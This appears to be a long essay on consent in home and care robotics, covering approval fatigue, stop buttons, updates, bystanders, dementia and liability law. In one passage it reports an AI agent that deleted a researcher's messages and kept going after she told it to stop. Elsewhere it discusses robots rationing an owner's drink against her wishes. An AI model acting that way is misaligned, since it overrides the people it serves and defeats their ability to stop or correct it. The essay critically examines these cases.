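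Frequent requests can also fail to protect people, because people stop reading them. The best evidence comes from coding agents, AI systems that write and run software and ask before taking certain steps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

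Anthropic published the result to support replacing these requests with an automated check, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. An owner would probably take more care with her own belongings. Still, a robot that asked one question for each of 20 daily tasks would reach 50 questions in two and a half days, and nobody knows whether a night's sleep restores an owner's attention.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 33.6% of the 107 who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful with requests over time. The researchers warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. If an owner has said yes to requests about 40 piles of paper, her robot shouldn't conclude that she wants it to stop asking about paper.

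Letting people write their own rules doesn't necessarily help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the unwanted actions when the agent asked. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who had no rules and approved or refused every action.

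The wording of a request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes approval requests that show a command but not its effect on the user's files. A robot's question "Clear the blue box?" has the same fault if the owner has forgotten what is inside. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that judging an action may require information beyond the action. For instance, putting a bag by the front door is harmless unless another robot takes everything there to the tip.

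In Anthropic's data, users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans may be easier to disagree with, but people seem to think about them more. A robot could therefore show its owner one list each evening, with photographs, of the things it proposes to throw away. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. An owner could then tell the robot whether "no" means "keep this letter" or "never sort my papers".

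Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. A similar check might protect an owner's letters better than her own answers would when she is tired. But it can't consent for her, because showing that an act is harmless doesn't show that she permitted it.

An owner who approves a request by habit has still said yes, and people are normally answerable for what they say. But a maker that sends dozens of requests a day should expect some thoughtless answers, so it can't treat a single "yes" as strong evidence that she meant to give up something irreplaceable.

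### Stopping the robot

Many people assume that an owner who keeps using her robot still consents to it. John Locke made a similar claim about government, holding that people tacitly consent to it by living in its territory. Singh reports the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's objection that this makes consent empty, because the government then rules people who consent and people who don't in the same way.

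In *Tacit Consent and Political Obligation* (1976), the philosopher A. John Simmons allows that silence can express consent, but only if people know that their silence will count, have a reasonable time and an easy way to object, and would not suffer extremely for objecting. By this standard, an owner's continued use of a robot is little evidence that she consents to an act she doesn't know it performs. A stop button she can't reach from the floor doesn't give her an easy way to object.

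Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place*, showed four older adults videos of a robotic cabinet and cart. The participants often wanted the robot to ask before it closed a drawer or moved, though they welcomed unprompted help when their hands were full. Lee and colleagues recommend letting people pause, cancel or override the robot easily, and giving them another way to control it if speech recognition fails. These recommendations are sensible, though four people can't represent older adults in general.

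The stop must also work when the robot's main software doesn't respond to it. Yan describes how a safety researcher told an AI agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop. A spoken "stop" that the control model has to interpret could fail in the same way, so a robot needs a separate mechanism that overrides the model.

Freezing is sometimes the wrong way for a robot to stop. If the owner says "stop" when the robot has lifted her halfway off the floor, it should lower her gently. Madan and colleagues built a bathing robot that responds to remarks such as "my stomach hurts a bit". It moves to a safe position, works out in a simulation how to press less on that part of the body, and then continues. In a small test, seven of eight people preferred it to a simpler version. It lets a person object to the pressure without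 ending the bath, but she must also be able to tell it to end the bath.

To object in time, people need to know what the robot will do next. *Mirror Skin* (2025) presents a robot skin that shows where the robot is about to touch someone, and reports a virtual reality test of how quickly people understood it. If an owner can see the display, it could give her time to pull her arm away.

Stopping a robot doesn't undo what it has already done. It can put back a cup it moved, but it can't reverse an injury such as a cracked rib. If the robot keeps discarded paper for a week, the owner can withdraw permission on Thursday for what it cleared on Monday, while the paper can still be recovered. Permission for recordings is harder to withdraw. The maker can delete the files, but if it has already trained a model on them, it may have to retrain the model to remove their influence.

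Some kinds of consent can take longer to withdraw than others. Anyone the robot is touching should be able to stop it at once. But the owner who set a limit on her drinking expected to change her mind, and an instant override would defeat the limit's purpose. She could tell the robot in the morning to wait half an hour before obeying a new request for wine. If she still wants the glass after that, the robot should bring it. This gives her some help keeping to her plan without giving the robot authority over her.

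### Depending on the robot

Suppose a robot gets its owner out of bed, washes her and brings her meals, and no human carer is available. She can press the stop button whenever she likes, but if she leaves the robot off she stays in bed, so keeping it on doesn't show that she consents to its decisions. David Hume made a similar objection to Locke in 1748, comparing the subject of a government to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep. Staying aboard doesn't show that the man consents to the captain's rule, because he could leave only by jumping into the ocean.

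An owner who depends on the robot can still validly agree to being lifted out of bed each morning, just as a patient with only one possible treatment can validly agree to it. But her continued use of the robot no longer shows that she accepts everything else it does. If it starts rationing her wine, she may keep the robot only because she needs its help to get out of bed.

Singh asks whether consent from a desperate person is right, and Haklidir admits that the proposed consent system can't detect whether someone was pressured into agreeing. Better software is unlikely to solve this, because the pressure comes from the lack of alternatives. The robot's design can still help, and should let the owner stop it from sorting her papers or recording in her bedroom without losing the lifts. A maker that offers only all or nothing uses her need for one service to get permission for the others.

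She also needs another source of help. In *Stakeholder Perspectives on Whether and How Social Robots Can Support Mediation* (2025), a study of robots to support disabled university students, participants wanted users to have a say in how they give and withdraw consent, and the option of turning to a person instead. A university can usually provide someone during office hours, but a person who needs lifting at six in the morning may have nobody to turn to, whatever the maker promises.

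### Updates

An owner's earlier consent can remain valid after a software update. If the update makes the robot's hand close more smoothly around a cup, the robot is still doing what she permitted. But if the robot starts photographing her correspondence, the maker can't rely on the permission she gave for tidying. Other updates keep the same task but change its risks, such as a new way of holding people during a lift. Her general permission to be lifted may still apply, but the maker should tell her about the new hold before the robot uses it.

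A useful test is whether the update changes something she considered when she gave permission, or something she would reasonably have expected the maker to mention. By that test, the maker should ask again if the updated robot will discard new kinds of things, touch people differently, send out new information or refuse requests it used to carry out.

In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review of its coding agent's actions the default on several plans. Users who had never chosen a setting received a notice, and their new sessions then used the automated check. Anthropic asked some users who had chosen a different setting whether they wanted to switch, and it left settings fixed by an administrator unchanged. This respects explicit choices, but it treats people who never chose as willing to accept a new default. That may be fair for software that users can switch back with a keystroke,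 but a notice wouldn't be enough for a robot that lifts people.

Before releasing an update, the maker can run the same tests on the old and new versions and tell owners about any important differences in how the robot lifts people or sorts paper. The maker can also leave new behaviour switched off until the owner agrees to it.

The owner must also be able to decline an update. If declining disables the robot, an owner who depends on it has little choice. But a maker can't support every old version forever, and an old version may have a security flaw that lets strangers control the robot. The maker could separate security repairs from changes in behaviour where possible, and otherwise give the owner time to arrange other help. If it does neither, the owner's acceptance shows mainly that she couldn't do without the robot.

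## People in the home who did not choose the robot

An owner's consent removes only her own complaints. If her robot clears the study and throws out her visiting sister's manuscript, the sister can still complain. The sister is a bystander, someone who is affected by the robot but did not choose it. The owner's partner, children, cleaner and visiting nurse are also bystanders.

The owner can make some decisions that affect everyone in the home. She can keep a robot in the hall even if a guest objects, because the hall is hers. But her control of the house doesn't extend to the people inside it, so she can't permit a robot to lift her sister or read her sister's post.

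### Dogs, gas stoves and robots

Hosts often expose their guests to risks without asking. A dinner guest may visit a house with a gas stove, steep stairs and a dog, and nobody thinks the host needed her consent to any of them. But she can demand reasonable care. The host should have the stove serviced and shut away a dog that has bitten someone. If the stove explodes after ten years without a service, the guest's complaint is that the host was careless, whether or not she knew the house had gas.

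These risks seem acceptable because they are small, because most households impose similar ones on each other, and because guests know how to behave around a dog or a stove. A robot may meet the first condition. At the hypothetical rate of one serious error in 10,000 tasks, a guest who is present for three tasks has about a 1 in 3,300 chance of being there when one goes badly wrong. A partner who is home all day is there for nearly all 7,300 tasks in a year. For now, robots mostly fail the other two conditions, because few guests own one and few know whether the host's robot looks behind itself before stepping back. The host has to make up for this by warning guests or keeping the robot out of the way. If she knows her robot is unusually dangerous, she should get their agreement before they come, as she should with a half-tamed dog.

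Some acts need a guest's agreement even if they carry almost no risk. A hired helper doing the robot's job may carry hot soup past a guest without asking, although he might spill it. Carrying the soup would wrong her only if someone was careless. But he may not pull her out of her chair, go through her handbag or film her in the bathroom without her agreement, because those acts would wrong her even if nothing went wrong. By this test, a robot may cross the room without a guest's permission but may not touch her, handle her things or keep recordings of her.

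### When a visitor's silence counts as agreement

Suppose the owner says at the door, "We have a robot, I hope you don't mind," and the visitor says nothing and comes in. By Simmons's standard for tacit consent, her silence isn't enough if she has just driven two hours and is standing in the rain, because objecting would be difficult and burdensome. She may give apparent consent by smiling politely, but the smile is weak evidence of what she wants. It would be much better if the owner messaged her the day before and offered to switch the robot off.

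The same message would do less for a cleaner or a nurse, who may lose work by objecting. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026), a study of smart homes, cites earlier research in which domestic workers were often exposed to surveillance devices but had no say over them. A cleaner who keeps turning up shows that she needs the job. An owner who wants the cleaner's real agreement has to offer her an alternative without penalty, such as leaving the robot off while she works.

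Silence also can't count as consent to anything the notice didn't describe. Makers of simpler devices have set a poor example. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (Liu, Acs and Biczók, 2025) examined the privacy policies of 20 brands of video doorbells and cameras. Some makers acknowledged that their products record people other than the owner, but did little more than add a disclaimer making the owner responsible for those people. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) found similar neglect in the apps that control such devices. It recommends asking people to opt in, pausing data collection during visits, and showing everyone present which settings are active.

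For a robot, an adequate notice would have to tell the visitor:

- what it records, who can see the recordings, and whether a remote operator may be watching;
- whether it will touch her or her belongings;
- how she can stop it, and that the host will put it away if she asks.

"We have a robot" conveys almost none of this. A notice can also go out of date, because makers sometimes add features such as facial recognition without telling bystanders or asking them again. Liu and colleagues include this threat in their analysis.

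Owners won't read all this to a plumber, so a robot that needs less permission would be more practical. If it kept no recordings of strangers, never touched them and left unfamiliar belongings alone, the owner could explain these limits in a sentence.

### Partners

Unlike a guest, a partner who lives in the home can't go home to get away from the robot. The partner also has as much say over the shared rooms as the robot's owner does. One of them can probably buy a dishwasher without asking the other, but both must agree to a robot with cameras in the bedroom. If the partner refuses, the owner can still keep the robot in her own study.

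Who controls the robot once it is in the home also matters. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) mentions the danger that domestic abusers will misuse home robots. A partner without a password may be unable to tell what the robot has recorded or who has been watching. He needs his own access to the settings and a way to stop the robot, but these won't protect him if he is afraid to use them.

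A robot can also reveal personal information to the people around it. *For You, Not for Everyone* (2026), a study of robot tutors, distinguishes what a robot learns about bystanders from what bystanders learn about its user, and suggests that people aren't entitled to someone's information just because they are familiar with that person. Suppose the owner sets up medicine reminders for her husband, and the robot tells him in front of their dinner guests to take his antidepressants. He never agreed to let the robot know about them or mention them in front of others.

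### Children

Parents can consent for their children. A mother can agree to her son's operation, and her agreement counts as his would if he were older. But she holds this authority for his sake, so she could let a robot carry him upstairs if there were good evidence that it did so as safely as a careful babysitter, but she couldn't let the maker test a new grip on him in return for a discount.

Most cases fall in between, because a robot that watches a child also gives the parent an evening off. The evening off gives her a reason to underestimate the risk, though it doesn't make her decision wrong, since tired parents hire babysitters too. She might ask whether a grandparent with nothing to gain would make the same choice.

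The parents of the autistic boy who met the robot NAO could consent for him, much as they could to speech therapy, provided they chose it for his benefit and were ready to stop if it upset him. Their consent to the session would not automatically let the robot's maker keep whatever he confided to it. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* leaves decisions about children's data to parents or guardians, which is sensible while the child is small, but the recordings may still exist when he is 40. Parents should also hear about the danger of attachment. Yap (2026), in *Experts warn of new risks as humanoid robots enter personal spaces*, reports that experts worry lifelike robots could make children and older people especially vulnerable to it.

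A child's own objections count for more as she grows up. If a six-year-old doesn't want the robot to dress her and her father is in the next room, he should dress her instead. A fifteen-year-old should be able to keep the robot out of her bedroom. The owner has no parental authority over a visiting child, so she has to ask the child's parents. They need a fuller notice than an adult guest would, since a toddler can't keep out of the robot's way.

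### When relatives choose the robot

Sometimes the owner doesn't live with the robot, as when a daughter buys one for her father, chooses the settings and goes home. If he can decide for himself, her acceptance doesn't count as his, however old he is. Ienca, Jotterand and colleagues (2016), in *Social and Assistive Robotics in Dementia Care*, warn that relatives should not force a robot on a capable person to reduce their own work.

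The European project ACCOMPANY studied conflicts of this kind while developing Care-O-bot 3, a robot meant to help older people stay in their own homes. Its researchers held 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom with older people, their relatives and other informal carers, and professional carers. Draper, Sorell and colleagues (2014), in *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*, count 123 participants, 55 of them in the older people's groups. The researchers wrote four stories in which values such as autonomy and safety conflict:

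- Marie, who has leg ulcers, ignores the robot's prompts to walk and has it fetch her water.
- Frank resists efforts to get him to join an online fishing forum.
- Nina is rude, and the robot could encourage her to be polite.
- Louis gambles online and doesn't want the robot to alert anyone when he falls.

Older participants mostly thought that the person living with the robot should have the final say, but some came close to the maker's argument. Bedaf, Draper and colleagues (2016), in *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey a command?*, quote a Dutch participant who said that someone who has chosen a robot must "accept the things it does". Bedaf and colleagues note that participants were not always consistent about this. The two views are more compatible than they seem, because participants assumed that Marie had agreed beforehand to what the robot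 was for. If she agreed to a robot that would coax her to walk, she can't complain much when it does. That doesn't help a maker whose customer agreed to a robot for chores and got one that limits her drinking.

Draper and colleagues conclude that nobody should compel an unwilling person to cooperate, but that a provider may reasonably take the robot back. They don't consider this coercion if the goals were reasonable and the person understood them from the start. Their view is plausible for the project's intended users, who needed only modest help, but much less so for someone who can't get out of bed without the robot.

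Participants gave autonomy less weight when serious harm was likely. Some older people worried that Marie would become dehydrated if the robot refused to fetch her water. Many participants wanted the robot to call for help if Louis couldn't get up, even though he had refused this, but they disagreed on how long it should wait. Some were also willing to trick people who refused. One suggested showing Frank the forum by pretending to have pressed the wrong button, which is hard to reconcile with respecting his decision.

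Relatives and professional carers expected older people to resist robots more than the older participants themselves did. People who have to guess what a parent would want could therefore overestimate the parent's resistance, though the carers may have been thinking of people frailer or more stubborn than those who volunteer for a focus group.

### Dementia

ACCOMPANY's intended users had no significant cognitive impairment, so its results can't settle what to do when a person can no longer decide. Ienca and colleagues adapt recommendations for dementia research to this problem. A person with dementia may be able to consent directly. If not, consent may come from an advance directive (instructions the person wrote while still capable) or from a representative.

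A diagnosis is a good reason to check someone's capacity, but it doesn't prove that he lacks it. He may understand what it means for a robot to bring him tea but not what it means for one to send recordings to his doctor. *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* discusses a sliding scale on which riskier decisions require greater capacity. Companionship would then require fairly little, but a humanlike robot may deceive him, and he may need more capacity to see that it is a machine. Since chatting, recording and lifting may each require a different level of capacity, one assessment on delivery day can't cover them all.

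Capacity can also change from day to day. In *Implications of Public Disclosure of Personal Information in a Mobile Alert App* (2025), which concerns people with dementia who go missing, a service provider says that capacity is "not an on/off button" and that someone may agree one day and object the next. *Enhancing Enrollment and Adherence in Long-Term Wearable Research on Dementia* (2025) includes a warning that people who forget why they are being monitored may become anxious and disable or destroy the equipment. Carers should therefore ask again, preferably when the person is at his clearest, but they shouldn't keep asking until he says yes.

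A representative has less freedom than an owner. An owner may risk losing her own letters just because she hates tidying. A daughter deciding for her mother has to follow her mother's values and known wishes, and consider her needs. If her mother always hated being watched, the daughter should keep the camera out of the bathroom, even if having it there would ease her own worry. She could accept a robot that chooses its own route to the kitchen, but she could hardly accept "whatever it decides", because she would have no way of knowing that those decisions served her mother.

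Researchers often combine a representative's consent with the person's own agreement at the time, called assent. In *Positive Emotional Responses to Socially Assistive Robots in People With Dementia* (2024), relatives consented for participants with moderate or severe dementia, and the researchers then explained the procedure to those participants in plain language and sought their approval. *Distributed agency in HRI* (2024) describes a robot in a care home for people with severe dementia. Legal guardians consented, and only the residents started close or physical contact. The researchers didn't question residents, because making decisions easily overwhelms people with dementia. A robot that keeps asking for permission could therefore distress the person it is supposed to protect. Letting residents start contact works well when a robot keeps them company, but not when it has to wash them.

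Assent is easy to overestimate. Deusdad (2024), in *Ethical implications in using robots among older adults living with dementia*, finds that most studies take acceptance for granted and notes that researchers judge consent from non-verbal signs. Some people are indifferent to the robot, which casts doubt on their acceptance even though it isn't a refusal. A man who sits still while a robot combs his hair may like it or may have given up objecting.

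Ienca and colleagues consider the best case to be a person who agreed to the robot in an advance directive, now enjoys it without visible distress, and has a representative who confirms the directive after observing him. They call this a triple protection, but it is closer to a double one, because the second and third protections both rely on his behaviour. The representative may also be the relative who gets the most rest from the robot, so an occasional visit from an independent nurse would add more than her confirmation does. Their advice to write directives about particular functions is very useful, because someone may welcome reminders but dread being washed by a machine.

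Suppose a man accepts robotic washing in a directive, and two years later he pushes the sponge away. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that wishes formed while a person was capable should generally prevail, because they express his view of how his whole life should go. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that this neglects the present person, whose interests may be quite different. Dresser's argument seems stronger for washing, because when the man wrote the directive, he couldn't know how frightening the robot would become once he no longer understood what it was. Unlike the owner who told her robot to delay her wine and could still cancel that rule, he can't rewrite his directive, so pushing the sponge away may be his only remaining way to withdraw consent.

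He still needs to be washed even if he resists, because leaving him dirty for weeks could make him ill, and people with dementia resist human carers too. But his resistance is a reason for the robot to stop, and for someone to try later or send a person instead. His directive can support washing that he tolerates, but it doesn't entitle a machine to hold him still. If force is ever necessary to prevent serious harm, a human carer should make that decision at the time.

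## What the law treats as accepted

If the owner sues over her cracked rib, the defendant can argue that she accepted the robot. How well that defence works depends on where she lives and what she is suing for. Courts apply separate rules to injuries, defective products and personal data, and her acceptance has a different effect under each.

### Taking on a known danger

Lawyers in English-speaking countries call this defence assumption of risk. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts § 496A* (1965), part of an influential summary of American law, gives the general principle. Someone who voluntarily assumes a risk of harm from another person's negligent or reckless conduct can't recover damages for that harm.

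A person assumes a risk expressly if she agrees in advance that the other party need not take care for her safety, and impliedly if a court infers this agreement from her conduct. A spectator at a baseball park, for example, tacitly agrees that the players may carry on without protecting her from the ball. A contractor also assumes a risk impliedly if he keeps using a machine after its supplier has ignored his warning that it is dangerous. He can't recover damages even if he acted sensibly because the risk was small compared with the value of the work.

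A court can find that someone assumed a risk by her conduct only if she herself knew, understood and appreciated the risk. The American Law Institute gives the example of two people who approach a man recklessly setting off fireworks. One knows the danger and comes to enjoy the show, while the other fails to notice a danger that a careful person would have noticed. If a rocket hits them both, only the second can recover damages. By the same logic, an owner who studies her robot's manual may have a weaker claim than one who never opens it.

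Knowing about danger in general is usually not enough to count as accepting a particular risk. In LSU Law's example, a physician who has a general anaesthetic implicitly accepts the risk of brain damage from lack of oxygen, because physicians know about it. Most patients don't, so courts now expect doctors to tell them. Assumption of risk becomes more effective as the information gets more specific.

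A warning that a robot "may act unexpectedly" is therefore a poor basis for this defence. If the robot lifted the owner as carefully as a trained carer would, the maker probably wasn't negligent and doesn't need the defence. The maker needs it if it was careless, for example by releasing the robot without testing its grip on fragile ribs. But the defence would then require the owner to have appreciated that the robot might grip frail people too hard, and the manual didn't mention that. Physician's Weekly makes a similar point about patients, who accept the risks of careful treatment but don't agree to careless treatment that causes the same injury. The owner's position would be worse if the robot had badly bruised her on Monday and she had asked it to lift her again on Tuesday.

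Arguing that she was lying on the floor and had no real choice might not help her. Under another section of the same Restatement, accepting a risk is involuntary if the *defendant's* wrongdoing left the person no reasonable alternative. A tenant who rents an obviously dangerous house because she can't afford a better one still assumes the risk. The maker didn't cause the owner's fall or her lack of a carer, so a court that followed this rule strictly could treat her request to be lifted as voluntary.

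Many courts and legislatures have since restricted the doctrine. Dorfman (2014), in *Assumption of Risk, After All*, attributes some of the hostility towards it to its harsh effects on workers injured in nineteenth- and early twentieth-century industrial accidents. American courts now often treat a decision to face a known danger as a form of carelessness, though many states do so only if the decision was unreasonable. This may reduce a person's damages without ending her claim. In Illinois, the defence also reduces damages when someone sues over a defective product, according to the Illinois Courts' jury instructions, *Assumption of Risk*.

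Dorfman thinks critics have gone too far, because the doctrine respects people's choices. A traveller who seeks out authentic local food and gets ill from it can't complain, since the illness resulted from a free choice. This is a good reason to keep some form of the defence, but it offers limited help to a robot's maker, because Dorfman leaves aside product liability, which an owner would probably rely on to sue over a robot's grip.

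### Accepting a risk and accepting a harm

In the earlier example, the owner who asks for a lift gives permission for the lifting but does not consent to the injury. Lawyers can agree with that and still deny her compensation. In Simons, *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, one person agrees to arm-wrestle another and gets hurt in the ordinary course of the match. Simons thinks it is usually more accurate to say that the law denies him damages because he consented to the match and to a risk of injury, rather than to the injury itself.

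Critics object that the last step needs its own justification because, as Dorfman reports their argument, agreeing to face a danger isn't the same as agreeing that the person who created it need not pay. According to Simons, English and Canadian law apparently make this distinction. A passenger who knowingly accepts a lift from a drunk driver can still sue unless she believed that getting in meant giving up her right to do so.

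Simons thinks this rule is a mistake, because ordinary people often don't know the legal effects of what they do. A wrestler who wrongly believes he can sue over a normal hold has still consented to it. That seems right for wrestling, which has well-known customs, but it is less convincing for household robots, because buyers have had no chance to learn what they are supposed to be giving up.

In *The Moral Significance of Risking*, the legal philosopher John Oberdiek (2012) argues that exposing another person to a risk needs justification even if no injury follows, because autonomy requires a range of options to choose from. Imposing a risk resembles laying a trap, which takes away the option of walking there safely even if nobody steps in it. Not every risk matters in this way, since a trap in a remote forest makes no difference to someone who spends her life in a city. Placani (2016),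 in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, similarly argues that intentionally imposing a risk on people who haven't consented can both wrong and harm them.

If Oberdiek is right, an owner who knows a robot's risks and freely chooses it has little complaint about being exposed to them, because she exercised her autonomy in choosing. But suppose an update doubles the chance that the robot will injure her when it lifts her, and the maker doesn't tell her. She didn't accept the larger risk, so the maker may have wronged her even if she is never injured. Without an injury, she would have trouble suing for negligence, which generally requires actual damage.

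### A gap in responsibility

Perhaps nobody is responsible for the cracked rib. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can create this situation. We normally hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. An operator who misuses an ordinary machine is responsible for the result, but if she follows the instructions and it still goes wrong, the maker is responsible. A learning machine's behaviour also depends on what it learns after it leaves the factory. Matthias concluded that if neither the maker nor the operator can predict or sufficiently control that behaviour, it would be unjust to hold either responsible. Society would then have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

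An owner could try to fill the gap by promising to answer for whatever her robot does. This wouldn't be a strange arrangement, since dog owners sometimes have to pay for bites they couldn't foresee. The promise could settle who pays, but it wouldn't make her blameworthy. She knows less than the maker about how the robot will behave and has less control over it, so by Matthias's own conditions we have even less reason to blame her than the maker. Her promise also wouldn't bind a guest whose rib the robot cracked.

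The gap may be smaller than Matthias thought. The maker couldn't predict each grip, but it controlled whether to sell a robot that lifts people, how thoroughly to test it, and how hard its motors could press. If it made those decisions badly, it can be responsible for an injury it didn't foresee in detail. Perhaps nobody is to blame if the maker decided well and the robot still did something nobody could have anticipated. Somebody still has to bear the cost of the injury, and lawmakers can assign it to the maker without blaming anyone.

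### Robots that keep learning in European law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), on defective products, largely takes this approach. It treats software as a product and lets a person claim compensation for a defect without showing that the maker was careless. It covers products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still governs older ones. Member states must write the new rules into national law.

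Under the European Union's directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how any ability to keep learning or acquire new features affects the product. According to the directive's preamble, people can legitimately expect a product's software to be designed to prevent dangerous behaviour, so a maker that gives a product the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. This undermines the maker's reply to the owner that it warned her the robot learns and may surprise her, because the maker remains liable for harm caused by that design.

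Courts look at the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, not at her own expectations. She is entitled to the same safety as her neighbours, even though she read the manual more carefully. According to the preamble, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a maker can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

Warnings and advertisements can still influence what the public may expect. A robot that its maker sells only for laundry, and that won't lift people, creates different expectations from one advertised helping a grandmother out of a chair. Courts must also consider the needs of the intended users. If a maker advertises its robot to frail people, a grip safe only for healthy adults probably isn't safe enough.

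The directive requires member states to ensure that no contract term limits or excludes the maker's liability to the injured person. A clause capping compensation at the buyer's deposit, or one in which she accepts whatever the robot decides, would have no effect on a valid claim for the cracked rib.

Selling the robot doesn't end the maker's responsibility for its software either. Makers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software within their control, including updates, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Software can remain within their control as long as they can supply updates. Under the preamble, a robot counts as newly placed on the market if an update or its own learning changes it substantially enough.

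### The cracked rib in a European court

The owner would have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury. A cracked rib alone doesn't prove this, since even careful carers sometimes crack ribs. But if she presents a plausible claim, the directive lets a court order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as a record of how hard the robot pressed. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective.

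The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that what she alleges is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the control model works, which even the maker may be unable to do. The maker can then try to rebut the presumption. She would probably win if the records show that the robot pressed twice as hard as trained carers do, but she might well lose, whatever the manual said, if they show an ordinary, careful lift.

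The maker could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. This defence comes closest to the argument from honest ignorance, but the maker must prove that even the most advanced accessible knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the robot was within the maker's control. What the maker itself knew doesn't matter. A maker can't use this defence if an available test it never ran would have revealed the dangerous grip. Member states may remove the defence for particular kinds of product.

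Her own fault can reduce or eliminate her compensation. The preamble's example is someone who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage. Accepting the robot isn't in itself fault, but asking it to lift her after a clear warning not to might be. Even then, a maker has to allow for predictable mistakes, including lapses of concentration and the behaviour of children.

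In July 2022, a chess-playing robot in Moscow gripped and broke the finger of its seven-year-old opponent. Lintvedt (2022) included the case in a lecture, *Deconstructing consent in human-robot interaction*. A chess official suggested that the boy had broken the safety rules by moving too soon. Russia isn't bound by European law, but in a European court that argument would be a weak defence, because a maker should expect excited children to move too soon.

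The directive would help much less with the owner's other complaints. It covers destroyed property, but it defines a defect as a lack of safety rather than unfitness for use. A court might decide that a robot that throws away letters is bad at tidying but not unsafe. Even if she won, she might recover little for the letters, since they may have almost no market value. National law would determine whether she could recover anything for her distress. A refused drink doesn't count as damage unless it leads to harm such as an injury.

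### Warnings and waivers in American law

American law differs from state to state, but a good warning often helps a maker more there than in Europe. Under the Third Restatement, the successor to the summary of 1965, a product is defective if a reasonable warning could have reduced its *foreseeable* risks and leaving the warning out makes the product not reasonably safe, as Jotwell quotes the rule. The American Law Institute reports that Utah's Supreme Court decided a maker may be liable for failing to warn adequately of a risk that it knows or should know about. But Ausness notes that makers don't have to warn of hazards that the average consumer should know.

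A maker would therefore have to warn an American buyer that its robot can crack the ribs of frail people, if it knew or should have found out. It probably wouldn't have to warn her that a heavy robot can hurt someone if it falls on her. The Third Restatement also ties defective design to foreseeable risks, so she may have no claim for an injury that wasn't reasonably foreseeable. The responsibility gap is thus more likely to leave an American owner uncompensated than a European one.

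Under the Third Restatement's official comments, courts should not accept warnings as a substitute for a reasonably safe product. Some scholars dislike this rule because it may reward people who ignore clear warnings. But it seems unreasonable to let the maker print a warning if it could cheaply have limited the strength of the robot's grip instead, since a person who has fallen can do little to protect herself.

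What a buyer actually knew about a product can affect whether she can recover damages. Recreation Law describes a woman who bought a helmet that covered only part of her head. The court held that she couldn't recover damages because she knew which part it left unprotected and used it anyway. By contrast, a robot's owner can't tell how hard it will grip by looking at its hands.

A signed release can cover a particular risk that the signer didn't know about. In another case covered by Recreation Law, the court asked only whether the release covered the injury. This is close to the blanket acceptance that a robot maker would like, but the case concerned a recreational activity, and American law gives sellers of products less freedom to disclaim liability. According to Sophia, a disclaimer doesn't affect a strict liability claim under the Second Restatement, and the Third doesn't let commercial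 sellers of new products disclaim liability for injuring people. A company that sends its own robot to clean someone's home might have more success with a waiver, because it is providing a service.

An American maker would be in a much better position over the cracked rib if it had told the owner that, for example, one in 5,000 lifts cracks a rib in someone her age. It would have met its duty to warn of that risk and would have good evidence that she knew about it. The same warning wouldn't protect a maker in Europe if the public is entitled to expect a safer lift.

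### When a robot's decision is an automated decision

If the owner lives in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data, may give her a better basis for objecting to the refused drink. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent.

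The last exception lets people accept decisions by machines if they explicitly consent. Buying a robot isn't enough, because explicit consent requires an express statement. The person must give it freely, for a specific purpose and with adequate information, and must be able to withdraw it at any time. Even after consenting, she can give her point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to review it. A maker that relied on her explicit consent to let its robot ration her wine would need somebody available to hear her objection.

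Most household decisions, such as which room to clean first, probably fall outside Article 22 because they don't significantly affect anyone. European regulators' guidelines give examples of decisions that do, such as refusing someone credit or a job, or affecting their access to health services. Destroying family letters may matter more to the owner than a rejected loan application, but it fits Article 22 poorly because the robot was classifying paper, not assessing her. Article 22 also covers only solely automated decisions, which excludes any that a remote operator actually makes.

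Refusing a single drink is probably too minor for Article 22 to apply. The case is stronger if the robot estimates how drunk she is every evening and enforces a limit she can't get around because she can't walk to the kitchen. That limit could significantly affect how she lives. It might also depend on information about her health, which Article 22 restricts further.

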